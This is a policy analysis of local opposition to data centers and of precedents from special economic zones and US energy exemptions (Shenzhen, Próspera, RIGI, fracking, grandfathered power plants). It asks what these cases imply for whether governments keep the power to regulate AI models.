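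Voters went further in November. Liu and colleagues count more than 40 successful local measures to pause or restrict data centers, at least 17 of them total bans. Heath cites a preliminary tally in which opponents won 40 of 41. The often-quoted figure of 46 out of 47 covers all of 2026 up to November 13, as McCauley (2026) shows in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. The counts may differ partly because opponents sometimes won by defeating a measure, as in Boulder City. Nearly 71% of voters there refused to allow data centers on about 14,000 acres of city land, though their vote does not bind the Bureau of Land Management.

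Such lopsided results don't show what the country as a whole thinks, because people tend to put data centers on the ballot where they are already angry about them. Polls are a better measure of national opinion. In September the Pew Research Center found that about three in five Americans would not want a new data center in their community, and Heatmap later found that 71% opposed one near their home. The gap could reflect the wording, the date or the samples. Both figures are high, but neither measures what Americans want done about AI models.

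Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counted at least 106 projects worth about $198 billion that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. The total combines blocked projects with those that are only delayed, and opposition may not have caused every case. For April to June 2025, the tracker counted 20 projects worth $98 billion. The number of projects per quarter therefore rose from 20 to an average of 53, but their value per quarter barely changed, from $98 billion to $99 billion. The average project value fell from about $4.9 billion to $1.9 billion, either because opposition has spread to smaller projects or because the tracker has become better at finding them.

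### Did the bypassing provoke the opposition?

Some people in Boulder City were angrier because the federal government had bypassed them, but that probably doesn't explain much of the national backlash. The town's planning commission had rejected the project a month before the Bureau of Land Management approved it. Local resistance was already holding up projects in the spring of 2025, before Trump issued his order on data centers that July. Most of the towns that voted in 2026 were dealing with private land, where the federal government had not taken the decision away from them.

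Opposition to data centers grew fast after the federal push began. Christian Britschgi, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, recalls that a year earlier most of the public had no interest in data centers and people with an opinion were evenly split. Federal policy may have contributed by making data centers a national, partisan issue. But rising electricity bills, many more proposed sites and general unease about AI would have produced the same growth, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

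Researchers could get better evidence by comparing towns with similar projects, to see whether opposition grew more after a higher government overrode the local decision than it did in towns with no override. State laws that limit towns' authority would suit this comparison well, because they take effect on a known date and apply only within the state. A survey could also describe the same data center to two random groups, telling one that the town had approved it and the other that a federal agency had approved it over the town's objection. If bypassing the town matters, the second group should be clearly more hostile.

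About two-thirds of voters in Conneaut, Ohio, which had no federal override, backed a moratorium, while opponents won 71% of the vote in Boulder City. Two towns are too few to establish whether the override in Boulder City increased opposition, but if other towns without one voted much the same way, it would seem to have added little.

The issue also did not clearly change who governs. Heath describes a Heatmap analysis that found communities fighting data centers largely voted for the same parties as before. Boulder City's mayor, who had been open to a data center, won re-election with about 77% of the vote. In a Nevada exit poll, a quarter of voters called data centers a crucial factor, but David Damore, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thought those voters were probably leaning Democratic anyway. New governors may matter more. Democrats in at least nine states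 won after campaigning to pause or restrict data centers, according to Liu and colleagues.

### Local vetoes and national AI policy

Even someone who wants AI development to slow down could reasonably say that town votes are a bad way to do it. Hollis, Maine, planned to vote on December 8 on a 180-day pause covering any data center above 2,500 square feet, a threshold that would include a small server building and is unrelated to frontier training. Mandan, North Dakota, was due to decide a week later whether to ban sites of 25 megawatts or more. That threshold is more relevant to frontier training, but the developer of a large training cluster could try thousands of other towns. A few thousand local voters also have no obvious right to settle a question that affects the whole country.

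Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects data center developers to offer towns larger concessions to avoid an "effective social veto", such as paved roads, a new school or ballpark, and hospital improvements. Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about its pending projects. These are real gains for residents, but none of them would help anyone find out whether an AI model is dangerous, and a town that has won a school has less reason to hold out for anything else.

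The case for local vetoes rests on their combined effect. Aton points out that a patchwork of rules adds time and expense, and that companies now have to lobby hundreds of local governments. One federal law would be much easier for them to influence. Delay also gives Congress time, and the November votes showed its members that data centers are unpopular. But local refusals only put political pressure on Congress and don't give local governments control over AI. Congress could respond by protecting electricity customers, as it did in BAAJA, without regulating AI models.

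Congress could override towns on some questions about data centers and leave the rest to them. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local governments keep deciding where mobile phone masts go. It barred them from refusing a mast over the environmental effects of its radio emissions if the mast met federal standards, and it required them to decide within a reasonable time and give reasons in writing. A similar law for data centers could leave noise, water and land use to towns and give a federal regulator sole authority over the safety of AI models. The arrangement worked for masts because a federal agency already had standards for radio emissions. There is no federal standard for AI models yet, so a law that only barred towns from considering model safety would take the question away from them without assigning it to anyone else.

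States are in a stronger position than towns because they can regulate both data centers and AI developers. New York has a moratorium on data centers, an AI safety law about to take effect, and an office that can write further rules under that law. Its legislature could try to link the moratorium to AI safety, for example by exempting only companies that submit to independent testing. A company would surely sue, and might leave for another state. No town could offer such an exemption, and neither could New York if Congress barred states from regulating AI development and left them only zoning.

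## What did special economic zones do to the states that made them?

Long before AI data centers existed, governments were suspending ordinary rules to attract investors, usually by creating special economic zones. Some zones are more than forty years old, so we can see whether governments that later wanted different terms could still change the rules, and what they lost by doing so.

### How common zones are and how well they work

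The United Nations body for trade and development counted nearly 5,400 special economic zones in more than 145 economies in 2019, up from 4,000 five years earlier (UNCTAD, 2019). Close to half were in China. In most zones, companies pay lower taxes, import parts without customs duty and deal with one office instead of several, but the country's other laws still apply to them.

The economic record of special economic zones is mixed. A 2008 World Bank review counted about 3,000 zones with more than 68 million workers, and found that many had failed because governments chose poor locations, ran the zones badly or relied too heavily on tax holidays. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2019* also concluded that many zones had fallen short of expectations. In a study published that year, Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate growth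 in 346 zones across 22 emerging economies, because few zones publish comparable figures. They found that fast growth was hard to sustain, and that zones that were large or close to big cities tended to do better. A government can therefore give up substantial tax revenue and authority yet attract little investment.

These studies measured jobs, trade and growth, but not whether a government could still regulate the companies in its zones. The evidence on that point comes from individual countries.

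### Shenzhen and what the Chinese state kept

China approved its first zones in August 1980. The most famous was Shenzhen, then a stretch of farmland and small towns on the border with Hong Kong. Foreign companies there paid 15% income tax, about half the usual rate, and could import machinery duty-free. They could also hire and fire workers more freely than companies elsewhere in China.

The state still had several ways to control Shenzhen. It owned the land and sold only the right to use it for a fixed period, which was 50 years at the city's first public land auction in 1987. The Communist Party appointed the city's leaders and chose their next posts, so officials who defied Beijing risked their careers. State banks supplied much of the credit for construction. In 1985, when the zone was importing far more than it exported, central leaders restricted that credit and many building projects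 stopped. That summer Deng Xiaoping, the zone's most powerful supporter, called Shenzhen an experiment that had yet to prove itself.

Beijing also kept the power to revise the zone's privileges, though it was slow to use it. In the mid-1990s the economist Hu Angang argued that Shenzhen no longer deserved special treatment. The city's party secretary publicly defended the privileges, and the low tax rate stayed in place for another decade. In 2007 the national legislature adopted a single 25% rate for the whole country. Companies already in the zone got five years to adjust but no compensation. Their rate rose in yearly steps from 15% to the full 25% in 2012, except for some high-technology firms that qualified for a lower rate.

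The central government could be much harsher with zones it had not approved. Local officials had created thousands of them, often to sell farmland to developers. Between 2003 and 2006 Beijing cut the number of development zones from 6,866 to 1,568.

Sebastian Heilmann, a German political scientist, calls this way of governing "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials try a policy within limits the central government tolerates. Central leaders watch the results and then extend, change or stop the policy. Shenzhen's land auction, for example, was hard to reconcile with the constitution of the time, but within months the legislature amended the constitution to allow the sale of land-use rights everywhere.

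Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied 633 Chinese policy trials since 1980 and found that in more than 80% of them, officials had picked places that were already richer than average. This means they were not scientific experiments, and a policy that worked in such a place might fail elsewhere. But the trials did leave the central government free to change its mind.

The economist Jin Wang (2013) estimated the effects of China's zones, which were created in several rounds, by comparing cities that got one early with cities that got one later, before and after each round. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. Wang found that the zones raised foreign investment per person by about 22% and did not appear to drive out domestic investment. Wages rose by more than the local cost of living. The later zones brought smaller benefits and did more to draw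 companies away from other places, perhaps because a privilege is worth less once many cities have it.

China attracted a great deal of foreign investment without promising to keep its rules the same, which is evidence against the view that investors always demand such a promise. But Shenzhen had unusual advantages. It was next to Hong Kong, whose manufacturers wanted cheap labour and often had relatives across the border. Many of the early factories made toys, clothes and simple electronics, and their owners could recover the cost quickly. A company asked to invest $10 billion in one site has more to fear from a change in policy.

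### Honduras's self-governing zones

Honduras gave its zones far more independence. A 2011 law created "special development regions" inspired by the American economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court struck it down in October 2012. Two months later Congress dismissed four of the judges in the court's constitutional chamber, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history strongly critical of the zones. In 2013 Congress amended the constitution and passed a new law for Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). The court upheld the new framework in 2014.

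A 21-member committee oversaw Honduras's zones, according to CSIS's *What Are the Zones for Employment and Economic Development in Honduras?* National law still applied to defence, foreign relations, elections and some other matters. But the charter of the best-known zone, Próspera, on the island of Roatán, provided for its own police, prosecutors and prisons, and named a private company as the default arbitrator of disputes. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), the main public account of the legal facts, gives December 29, 2017 as the date of both Próspera's application and the committee's approval.

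The 2013 law was also meant to bind later governments. Officials could sign "legal stability agreements" with investors, and if Congress repealed the law, it would stay in force for the period set in the agreement, with a minimum of ten years. Próspera's American developer, Honduras Próspera, signed such an agreement in March 2021. It was to last until January 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever came first. The two sides amended it on November 18, 2021, ten days before a general election in which the leading opposition candidate, Xiomara Castro, promised to abolish the zones.

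After Castro won, the Honduran Congress repealed the zone law in April 2022. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but the amendment needed a second vote in the next legislative session, and that vote never succeeded. In September 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the whole framework had been invalid from the start. The ruling barred new zones, but the court's spokesman said the court would have to explain separately what should happen to the existing ones, according to Stabroek News' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024).

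Each side says the other packed the court. Opponents of the zones point to the judges dismissed in 2012, while the company says Castro's government filled the court with allies before the 2024 ruling. Both complaints may be partly right. If so, investors can't predict much about the next court's decisions from the 2014 approval or the 2024 annulment, which helps explain why foreign companies want someone other than Honduran judges to hear their claims.

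### Próspera's claim

In December 2022, Honduras Próspera and two related companies took the dispute to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution where investors can bring claims against governments. They filed under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. According to Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*, they initially sought up to $10.775 billion. That was about a third of Honduras's annual economic output.

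Honduras argued that the companies should have gone to its courts first. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2025. The trade agreement requires investors to give up their right to sue in Honduran courts before they start arbitration, so Honduras could not also require them to finish a case there first.

The claim is now much smaller. In Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), filed in October, the companies ask the tribunal to order Honduras either to restore their rights and pay for their losses so far, or to pay them $1.63 billion. That figure is the difference between the $1.69 billion they estimate their business would have been worth without the government's actions and the $63.7 million they estimate it is worth now. They also want $1 million for harm to their reputation and staff. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims*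 (2026) still gave the claim as $10.8 billion six months after the companies had reduced it.

Próspera's own administration said the zone had attracted more than $150 million in investment (Próspera ZEDE, 2024). Even the smaller claim is about eleven times that, because the companies want the profits they expected to make as well as the money they spent. By contrast, Section 1401 of BAAJA limits a developer's compensation to 25% to 50% of its costs, which would be at most $75 million on an investment of $150 million.

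The companies may not win. Honduras says that the stability agreement never bound the state, that Próspera was not set up as the zone law required, and that the trade agreement lets a government protect its essential security interests. It asked the tribunal to rule on its objections to jurisdiction first. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) denied that request in March, partly because some objections could not be separated from the facts of the case and others would not have ended the case. The arbitration has therefore moved on to the merits.

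The length of the promised stability is also in dispute. Under the agreement's terms, protection would end ten years after the repeal, in April 2032. The companies claim 50 years because Honduras promised that much to Kuwaiti investors in a separate treaty, and the trade agreement's most-favoured-nation clause entitles American investors to treatment as good as investors from other countries receive. If the argument succeeds, a government that promised one investor ten years of stability could be bound for decades by a promise it made to another.

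Castro tried to avoid the system altogether by withdrawing Honduras from ICSID. The country gave notice in February 2024 and left that August, but the case continued because the companies had filed it earlier. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the convention again in March 2026 to reassure investors. Honduras's renewed membership took effect on August 16 (Mason, 2026, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*).

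The zone still exists. In September 2026, more than four years after the repeal, Próspera appointed its own prosecutor, and the lawyer who represents the Honduran state said the appointment was illegal (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal*). Days later the state filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone, and Próspera proposed talks (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*). Honduras repealed the law with a vote in Congress, but it has had much more trouble making the repeal take effect on Roatán and still doesn't know how much the repeal will cost.

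### How a stabilization clause works

Próspera's agreement contained a stabilization clause, which protects an investor against later changes in the law. Such clauses are common in contracts for mines, pipelines and power plants in countries where investors distrust the government. A *freezing clause* keeps the investor under the law as it stood when the parties signed. An *economic equilibrium clause* applies new laws to the investor but requires the government to compensate the investor for the cost, for example with a payment or a tax cut. Either kind can cover all laws or only some, such as tax laws.

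Suppose a country gives a data center 30 years of stability, and five years later passes a law requiring AI testing that costs the data center's owner $20 million a year. With a freezing clause that covers all laws, the owner can ignore the new requirement until the 30 years are up. With an equilibrium clause, the owner has to comply, but the government owes it $20 million a year for 25 years, or $500 million in total. If the clause covers only taxes, the owner has to comply and bears the cost itself.

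In a rich country, an equilibrium clause may harm the government's authority less than an exemption from new laws would, but a poor country might drop a new law to avoid compensating the investor. In 2008 Andrea Shemberg examined nearly 90 investment contracts and model contracts for the World Bank's private-sector arm and the United Nations' special representative on business and human rights. Contracts in developing countries were much more likely than those in the wealthy countries of the OECD to shield investors from new social and environmental laws, and none of the OECD contracts exempted investors from such laws.

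The clause would have little force if the government's own courts always made the final ruling on it. Investors therefore usually insist on international arbitration, and if the government refuses to pay an award, they can try to seize its commercial property abroad.

### Argentina's 30-year promise

Argentina promises investors stable rules in a general law. Its 2024 incentive regime for large investments, known as RIGI, is open to projects of at least $200 million in several industries, including technology. A company that joins pays 25% income tax instead of the usual 35% for large companies, and gets relief from customs duties and currency controls. For 30 years, the government may not apply heavier tax, customs or currency rules to the project, even if Congress repeals RIGI. The company can take disputes to international arbitration.

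The planned Stargate Argentina data center, which would have up to 500 megawatts of power, would use this regime. In October 2025 the government announced that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, a little-known energy company, for the $25 billion project in Patagonia, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI, Argentina partner on massive $25B Patagonia data center* (2025). A letter of intent does not commit anyone to build. New Energy Events' *OpenAI signs letter of intent for data center in Patagonia* reports that OpenAI would put in no money at the start and would buy computing capacity once the data center was built.

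RIGI mostly limits later laws on subjects that have little to do with AI. Argentina could still require developers to test their models. OpenAI would have to comply with that requirement, while the stability promise would belong to the company that owned the project. One broader provision voids any national, provincial or local rule that restricts or undermines the benefits RIGI grants. A data center's owner might invoke it against a rule that limited how much computing the site could do. The owner would have to show that the rule took away something RIGI had granted, which is much harder than showing that the rule was expensive.

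Raising the owner's taxes before the 2050s would be costly for Argentina, which has broken a promise to investors before. When it privatised its gas industry, it promised to let companies charge rates linked to the dollar, but it stopped doing so during its financial crisis of 2001 and 2002. Dozens of foreign investors filed claims over the government's crisis measures, and in 2005 a tribunal awarded one of them, the American company CMS, $133 million.

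### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain's AI Growth Zones change much less. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, where the country's fusion research agency has its headquarters, and the government has since named others in Wales, Scotland and the north-east of England. The government has offered developers help with planning and grid connections, as well as discounts on electricity, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, where there is often more wind power than the grid can carry south. At the maximum Scottish rate, a 500-megawatt data center running constantly at full power would save about £105 million a year.

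None of this restricts what Parliament can do later. If it passed a law on AI models next year, the law would apply inside a Growth Zone as it would elsewhere in Britain, and a developer could not demand compensation merely because its data center was in a zone.

The electricity discount could give the government some leverage, because developers would need it every year, whereas they need planning approval only once, before construction. Ministers could make the discount conditional on cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, if they set the condition before developers were entitled to the money. The selection criteria they published dealt with power, land and local benefits instead.

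### Saudi Arabia's draft law on data centers

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow data centers on Saudi soil to operate under another country's law. In the strongest version, a foreign government would have a data center for its own use under a treaty with Saudi Arabia, with privileges similar to an embassy's. In a weaker version, a commercial operator could serve foreign customers whose data remained subject to the laws and courts of their home country.

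The draft therefore goes well beyond taxes and planning. Once Saudi Arabia signed such a treaty, it could not tighten the rules for that data center on its own without breaking or withdrawing from the treaty. Some of the power it gave up would go to the other government. For example, Saudi authorities might have to help enforce an American court order, so the exemption could make it easier for an American official to inspect a model trained in Saudi Arabia.

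The draft is mainly about who controls data, and a customer's data is different from a model that a company trains on the site. A treaty would have to say which country's safety rules apply to the model. Otherwise each government might leave oversight of the model to the other.

### What separates the cases

| Case | What the special terms cover | What limits later law | Who decides a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
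| Shenzhen | Taxes, customs, land and labour | Very little | Chinese authorities |
| Honduran zones | Taxes, business rules, policing and courts | Stability for at least ten years after repeal | International arbitrators, for foreign investors |
| Argentina's RIGI | Taxes, customs and currency | A 30-year freeze on those subjects | International arbitrators, if the investor chooses |
| Britain's AI Growth Zones | Planning, grid connections and electricity prices | Nothing | British courts |
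| Saudi draft law | Which country's law applies | Treaties with other governments | Largely the other country's courts |

A government's later power seems to depend less on the size of an exemption than on whether the government promised not to withdraw it. Shenzhen's privileges were enormous by Chinese standards in 1980, but the state could still end them. The tax break under RIGI, Argentina's investment incentive regime, is fairly ordinary, but Argentina may be unable to end it for a generation without paying compensation.

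The subjects the promise covers matter at least as much as its length. Five years of exemption from all new laws might cost a government no revenue but prevent it from acting when it most needed to, whereas thirty years of fixed taxes would cost it money but leave it free to regulate AI.

China also kept control of land rights, credit and other things that companies still needed after building their factories. Honduras had little comparable to withhold, because the developers owned land and the zone ran its own administration. After repealing the law, the government was left with the police and the courts. This only partly fits Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain. The company could not move its investment off Roatán, as the theory would predict, but the arbitration claim made it expensive for the state to take advantage of that.

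### From factories to data centers

Most research on zones concerns factories, which governments wanted chiefly for the jobs. A government's dispute with companies in a large factory zone may put thousands out of work. A data center employs far fewer people once it is running, so a dispute with its operator puts fewer jobs at risk. The government could still depend heavily on the tax revenue, as some Virginia counties do.

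Data centers cost far more per worker than toy factories. In a 2019 study of Chinese zones, Yi Lu, Jin Wang and Lianming Zhu found that capital-intensive companies benefited more than labour-intensive ones. That suggests data center developers would respond well to a zone, but also that they would want firmer promises than the toy makers did, since they have more to lose. Countries without Shenzhen's advantages may have to offer terms closer to Argentina's.

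The Honduran case is a poor guide to disputes between the American government and American companies. Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so a Californian company can't take the United States to ICSID over a data center in Texas. It has to rely on the Constitution, its contracts and statutes such as BAAJA. American courts rarely award an owner decades of lost profits because a regulation changed. The case is much more relevant to countries trying to attract American AI companies, particularly countries with weak courts and little money.

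The effects of an AI zone would also be harder to contain. China fenced off Shenzhen, set up checkpoints, and required goods leaving the zone for the rest of the country to pass through customs. If a policy went wrong, most of the damage stayed inside. But a company that trained a model in a lightly regulated AI zone could copy it to computers on other continents within hours. Other governments could ban the model's sale but could not be sure of keeping it out. The case for using zones as controlled experiments is therefore weaker for AI safety rules than for tax or construction rules.

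Governments also know less about what they might be giving up than China did in 1980. Chinese officials could look at Hong Kong to see what factories did and how other countries regulated them. An official who signs a 30-year agreement for an AI data center in 2026 has no comparable example and can't predict which rules the country will want in ten years. A narrow promise about taxes would still be fairly safe, but one that covered future safety laws could give up far more than the official can foresee.

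## What did energy exemptions do to later regulation?

American energy law is a closer precedent for data centers than the special economic zones are. Congress and federal agencies have exempted classes of wells, power plants and power lines from ordinary rules, and later officials have tried to regulate them. These cases concern pollution, land and electricity, not AI models, but some of the same agencies now make decisions about data centers under many of the same laws.

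### Fracking and the drinking water law

To frack a well, a company pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure, which cracks the rock and releases oil or gas. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 required EPA to set minimum standards for state programs that control "underground injection". For two decades EPA held that these programs did not cover fracking, because the main function of a gas well is to produce gas, not to put fluid underground. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected that view in a case about Alabama.

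Congress overrode the court in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Section 322 removed fracking from the definition of underground injection unless the company used diesel fuel. For all other fracking, EPA could no longer require a permit under the Safe Drinking Water Act, or the inspections, records and reports that came with one. That made even the diesel exception hard to enforce. In 2011, House Democrats reported that companies had injected about 32 million gallons of diesel or fluids containing it between 2005 and 2009, apparently without permits. EPA did not finish its guidance on diesel permits until 2014.

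The exemption came just before fracking became the usual way to drill. By 2013, companies were fracking about 90% of new wells on federal land, according to an estimate in the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Petitions for Review of Final Agency Action* (2016).

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) tried to regulate these wells under its authority as manager of the land. It spent almost five years on a rule, received about 1.5 million comments on two drafts, and published the final version in March 2015. According to *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gilliam, 2020), a later ruling by a federal judge in California, companies would have needed BLM's approval for every fracking operation, not only unusual ones. They would also have had to build wells to a higher standard, store waste fluid in tanks instead of open pits, and disclose their chemicals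 in a public database. The rule would have restored some of the information and control that EPA had lost, but only on federal and tribal land.

Wyoming, Colorado and two industry groups sued. Judge Scott Skavdahl suspended the rule before it could take effect and struck it down in June 2016.

### How far the Wyoming ruling relied on the exemption

Judge Skavdahl first considered the laws BLM had cited. He read the Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 as a law about developing oil and gas, and the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 as mainly a law about planning land use. Neither mentions fracking. BLM had also previously said it lacked authority over fracking, which made him more sceptical when it claimed to have found that authority in old statutes.

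Those readings might have been enough to defeat the rule, but the judge also relied heavily on the 2005 exemption. Congress had stopped EPA from regulating fracking under a law written to protect drinking water. In the judge's view, it made no sense that Congress would leave another agency free to regulate it under general laws about land. In a later passage, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge called the rule an attempted "end-run around the 2005 EP Act".

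Larkin and Loris (2020) defend the ruling by arguing that Congress had transferred the job of regulating fracking to the states. The Center for Progressive Reform replies that Section 322 changes a definition only "for purposes of this part", meaning one part of the Safe Drinking Water Act, and that EPA has since regulated fracking under the Clean Air Act. Although BLM lost the case, the center has the better argument about the text, since excluding fracking from one program does not prohibit regulating it under others.

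The ruling no longer has any legal force. While the appeals were pending, President Trump took office and BLM began to withdraw the rule. The Tenth Circuit decided that the dispute was no longer ready for it to resolve, according to Justia's *Wyoming v. Zinke* (2017), and its *Judgment* (2017) vacated Skavdahl's decision and dismissed the appeals. Haynes Boone's *Tenth Circ. Dismisses Litigation Over Hydraulic Fracturing Rule* reports that the decision caused some confusion. In Earthjustice's *BLM fracking rule reinstated by Court of Appeals*, a lawyer for the environmental groups announced that the rule would take effect. BLM repealed the rule on December 29, 2017, and Gilliam upheld the repeal in 2020. The appeals court never decided whether the 2005 exemption limited BLM.

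The exemption was therefore only one cause of the rule's defeat. It gave opponents an argument that helped keep the rule suspended until voters elected an administration that didn't want it. BLM estimated that the repeal would save companies only 0.1% to 0.2% of the cost of drilling a well.

A similar argument about AI would need an exemption that dealt with AI itself. BAAJA shortens environmental reviews and limits lawsuits over them, so a judge would have little reason to conclude from it that Congress wanted nobody to test AI models. A law that removed AI training from one agency's authority would be more dangerous, because companies could cite it against every other agency that relied on a general statute.

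Skavdahl's reading of the land laws could limit BLM's power over AI even without an exemption. If BLM required its data center tenants to submit their models for testing, a tenant could object that a land law from 1976 doesn't mention AI. The objection would be stronger now than in 2016, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

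### What the states did in the gap

Relatively few states had fracking rules when BLM began work on its own in 2010. By the time it finished in 2015, 20 of the 32 states with federal oil and gas leases had them. The other 12 adopted or updated theirs over the next two years or so, according to the BLM analysis that Gilliam cites. Maryland banned fracking, and New York banned high-volume fracking.

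Together, the state rules covered less than the federal rule. Nearly all the states required companies to disclose their chemicals, and most had standards for the steel casing in the middle section of a well, but only a minority required companies to monitor the cement that seals the well off from groundwater. Regulation varied more among tribes than among states. California complained that the repeal left it to pay for all supervision of fracking on federal land in the state.

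The federal exemption left room for states to act, and they mostly did, though it took a decade and the results were uneven. States have also responded to federal inaction on AI, with three laws on frontier models. But Congress never barred states from regulating fracking, while several recent proposals would bar them from regulating AI development. Had Congress also barred state regulation when it exempted fracking in 2005, very little regulation would have protected groundwater during the fracking boom.

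### Drilling permits and the limits of an exemption

The 2005 Act also created five categorical exclusions for oil and gas projects on federal land. One covered new wells at sites where a company had drilled within the previous five years. Another covered disturbances of less than five acres, if the total on the lease stayed under 150 acres and officials had already studied the site. Companies still needed a drilling permit, but BLM could issue it without a new environmental review.

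The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the exclusions in 2009. From fiscal year 2006 to 2008, BLM used them to approve about 6,100 of 22,000 drilling applications, or 28%. GAO also examined a random sample of decision files from the field offices that had used them, though the sample was not designed to produce national estimates.

GAO found that some BLM offices had broken the law by approving several wells with one decision document or by allowing drilling after the five-year limit had passed. In 85% of the offices sampled, officials had also violated BLM's own guidance, most often by failing to explain properly why a project qualified. Many of these violations were technical, but GAO thought others were serious enough to have kept BLM and the public from learning what a project would do to the environment.

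An exemption with conditions still needs supervision. The Bureau of Land Management did not study the excluded wells in detail, so it was hard to notice when one did not qualify. A data center exclusion with a limit on acreage or water use could fail in the same way, especially if a developer applied for each building separately.

In 2010, under the next administration, BLM tried to tighten the exclusions by telling its offices not to use them in "extraordinary circumstances", such as a threat to a protected species. An industry group sued, and in 2011 a federal judge in Wyoming blocked the change because BLM had made it through internal guidance, without giving notice and taking comments. BLM had kept its power to refuse a drilling permit throughout, but it could not quickly restore the practice of studying each site before deciding.

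GAO's earlier work is also relevant to the claim that exemptions cause agencies to lose staff and skill. In 2005, before the exclusions existed, GAO reported that the number of drilling permits BLM approved each year had risen from 1,803 in 1999 to 6,399 in 2004. Officials at five of the eight field offices GAO visited said their staff had less time for environmental inspections because they were busy processing permits. Pressure to approve projects quickly had weakened enforcement without any exemption. The exclusions could in principle have freed staff to inspect wells, but the 2009 review does not establish whether BLM used the time for inspections.

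### Old power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to meet national emission standards. Existing plants mainly had to satisfy state plans for local air quality, which were often much less strict. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires a permit and modern pollution controls before a company builds a large new plant or makes a major change to an old one. Legislators expected the stricter rules to cover every plant eventually, as the old ones wore out.

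The economist Robert Stavins examined this kind of *grandfathering* in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006). Grandfathering has advantages, since fitting pollution controls into a new plant usually costs less than adding them to an old one, and owners who followed the rules when they built may reasonably see new demands as unfair. But lighter rules for old plants also give owners a reason to keep them running.

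Suppose an old plant produces electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour, and a new one could produce it for $28, including construction. Without regulation, the owner would build the new plant. If pollution controls add $6 to the new plant's cost but the old plant is exempt, the new plant costs $34 and the owner keeps the old one. If the old plant also needed controls, which added $8, it would cost $38 and the owner would replace it.

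The first two outcomes explain Stavins's point that grandfathering can sometimes cause more pollution than no rule at all. If an old plant is dirtier than an uncontrolled new one, a rule that applies only to new plants leaves the dirtier plant in operation.

There is some evidence that utilities kept old plants longer because new ones faced stricter rules. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 privately owned electric utilities from 1969 to 1983, and estimated in a 1993 paper that the stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years. They did not find that the extra age had clearly increased emissions, but their data end in 1983 and many of the plants kept running for decades. GAO reported in 2012 that generating units from 1978 or earlier had produced 45% of US fossil fuel electricity in 2010, but 75% of the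 sulphur dioxide from fossil fuel units.

Enforcement was slow because it depended on details of old repairs. An owner could do routine maintenance without a permit, but a major change brought the plant under New Source Review. In 1999 the federal government began suing utilities it accused of rebuilding plants piece by piece and calling the work maintenance. In 2007, thirty years after Congress created the requirement, American Electric Power settled one of these cases and agreed to spend about $4.6 billion on pollution controls.

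Grandfathering old power plants delayed strict national control of their emissions by two decades but did not prevent it. In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, including the old ones. Each plant had to hold an allowance for every ton it emitted, though Congress gave existing plants most of their allowances free to ease the change. Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions have since fallen by about 95%.

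AI rules could repeat the mistake if they applied only to new buildings. A company could keep avoiding them by putting its latest chips in its existing data centers. Companies and regulators would then argue over what counts as an upgrade, as they did over repairs under New Source Review. A rule that applied to each large training run, wherever it took place, would avoid most of these problems.

### Power lines and a federal override that nobody used

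The history of power lines shows that an exemption can have almost no effect for years. In 2005 Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) "backstop" authority over interstate lines. The Department of Energy first had to designate a corridor where the country badly needed transmission. FERC could then issue a permit if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year.

FERC interpreted "withheld approval" to include a state's refusal. In 2009 a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a state that refuses a line within the year has not withheld approval. FERC could therefore override states that delayed but not states that refused. In 2011 another appeals court threw out the only two corridors the Department of Energy had designated, partly because officials had not properly consulted the states. FERC approved no lines under this authority between 2005 and 2021.

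In 2021 Congress amended the law to let FERC act after a state refusal, and BAAJA has now extended that authority beyond the designated corridors. States that feared losing control in 2005 kept it for at least sixteen years, and opponents of the override had several chances to contest it before it affected any line.

This is good evidence that preemption may not transfer much power in practice, but weaker evidence that states can get their power back. Although the courts narrowed the federal authority, Congress widened it both times it returned to the subject. The design also mattered, because states could keep deciding applications unless FERC stepped in. By contrast, a law that barred states from enforcing AI rules would take effect at once, whether or not a federal agency acted.

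### Gas plants that leave the grid

The Acid Rain Program is now the subject of a dispute about data centers. On July 16, 2026, EPA said in a memo that the program does not cover "islanded" power plants, which have no connection to the public grid. The memo's example was a planned gas plant of about 500 megawatts that would serve only the data center next door. Nearly 60 islanded plants are already running or being built, according to The Next Web's *The AI boom needs power and rockets*.

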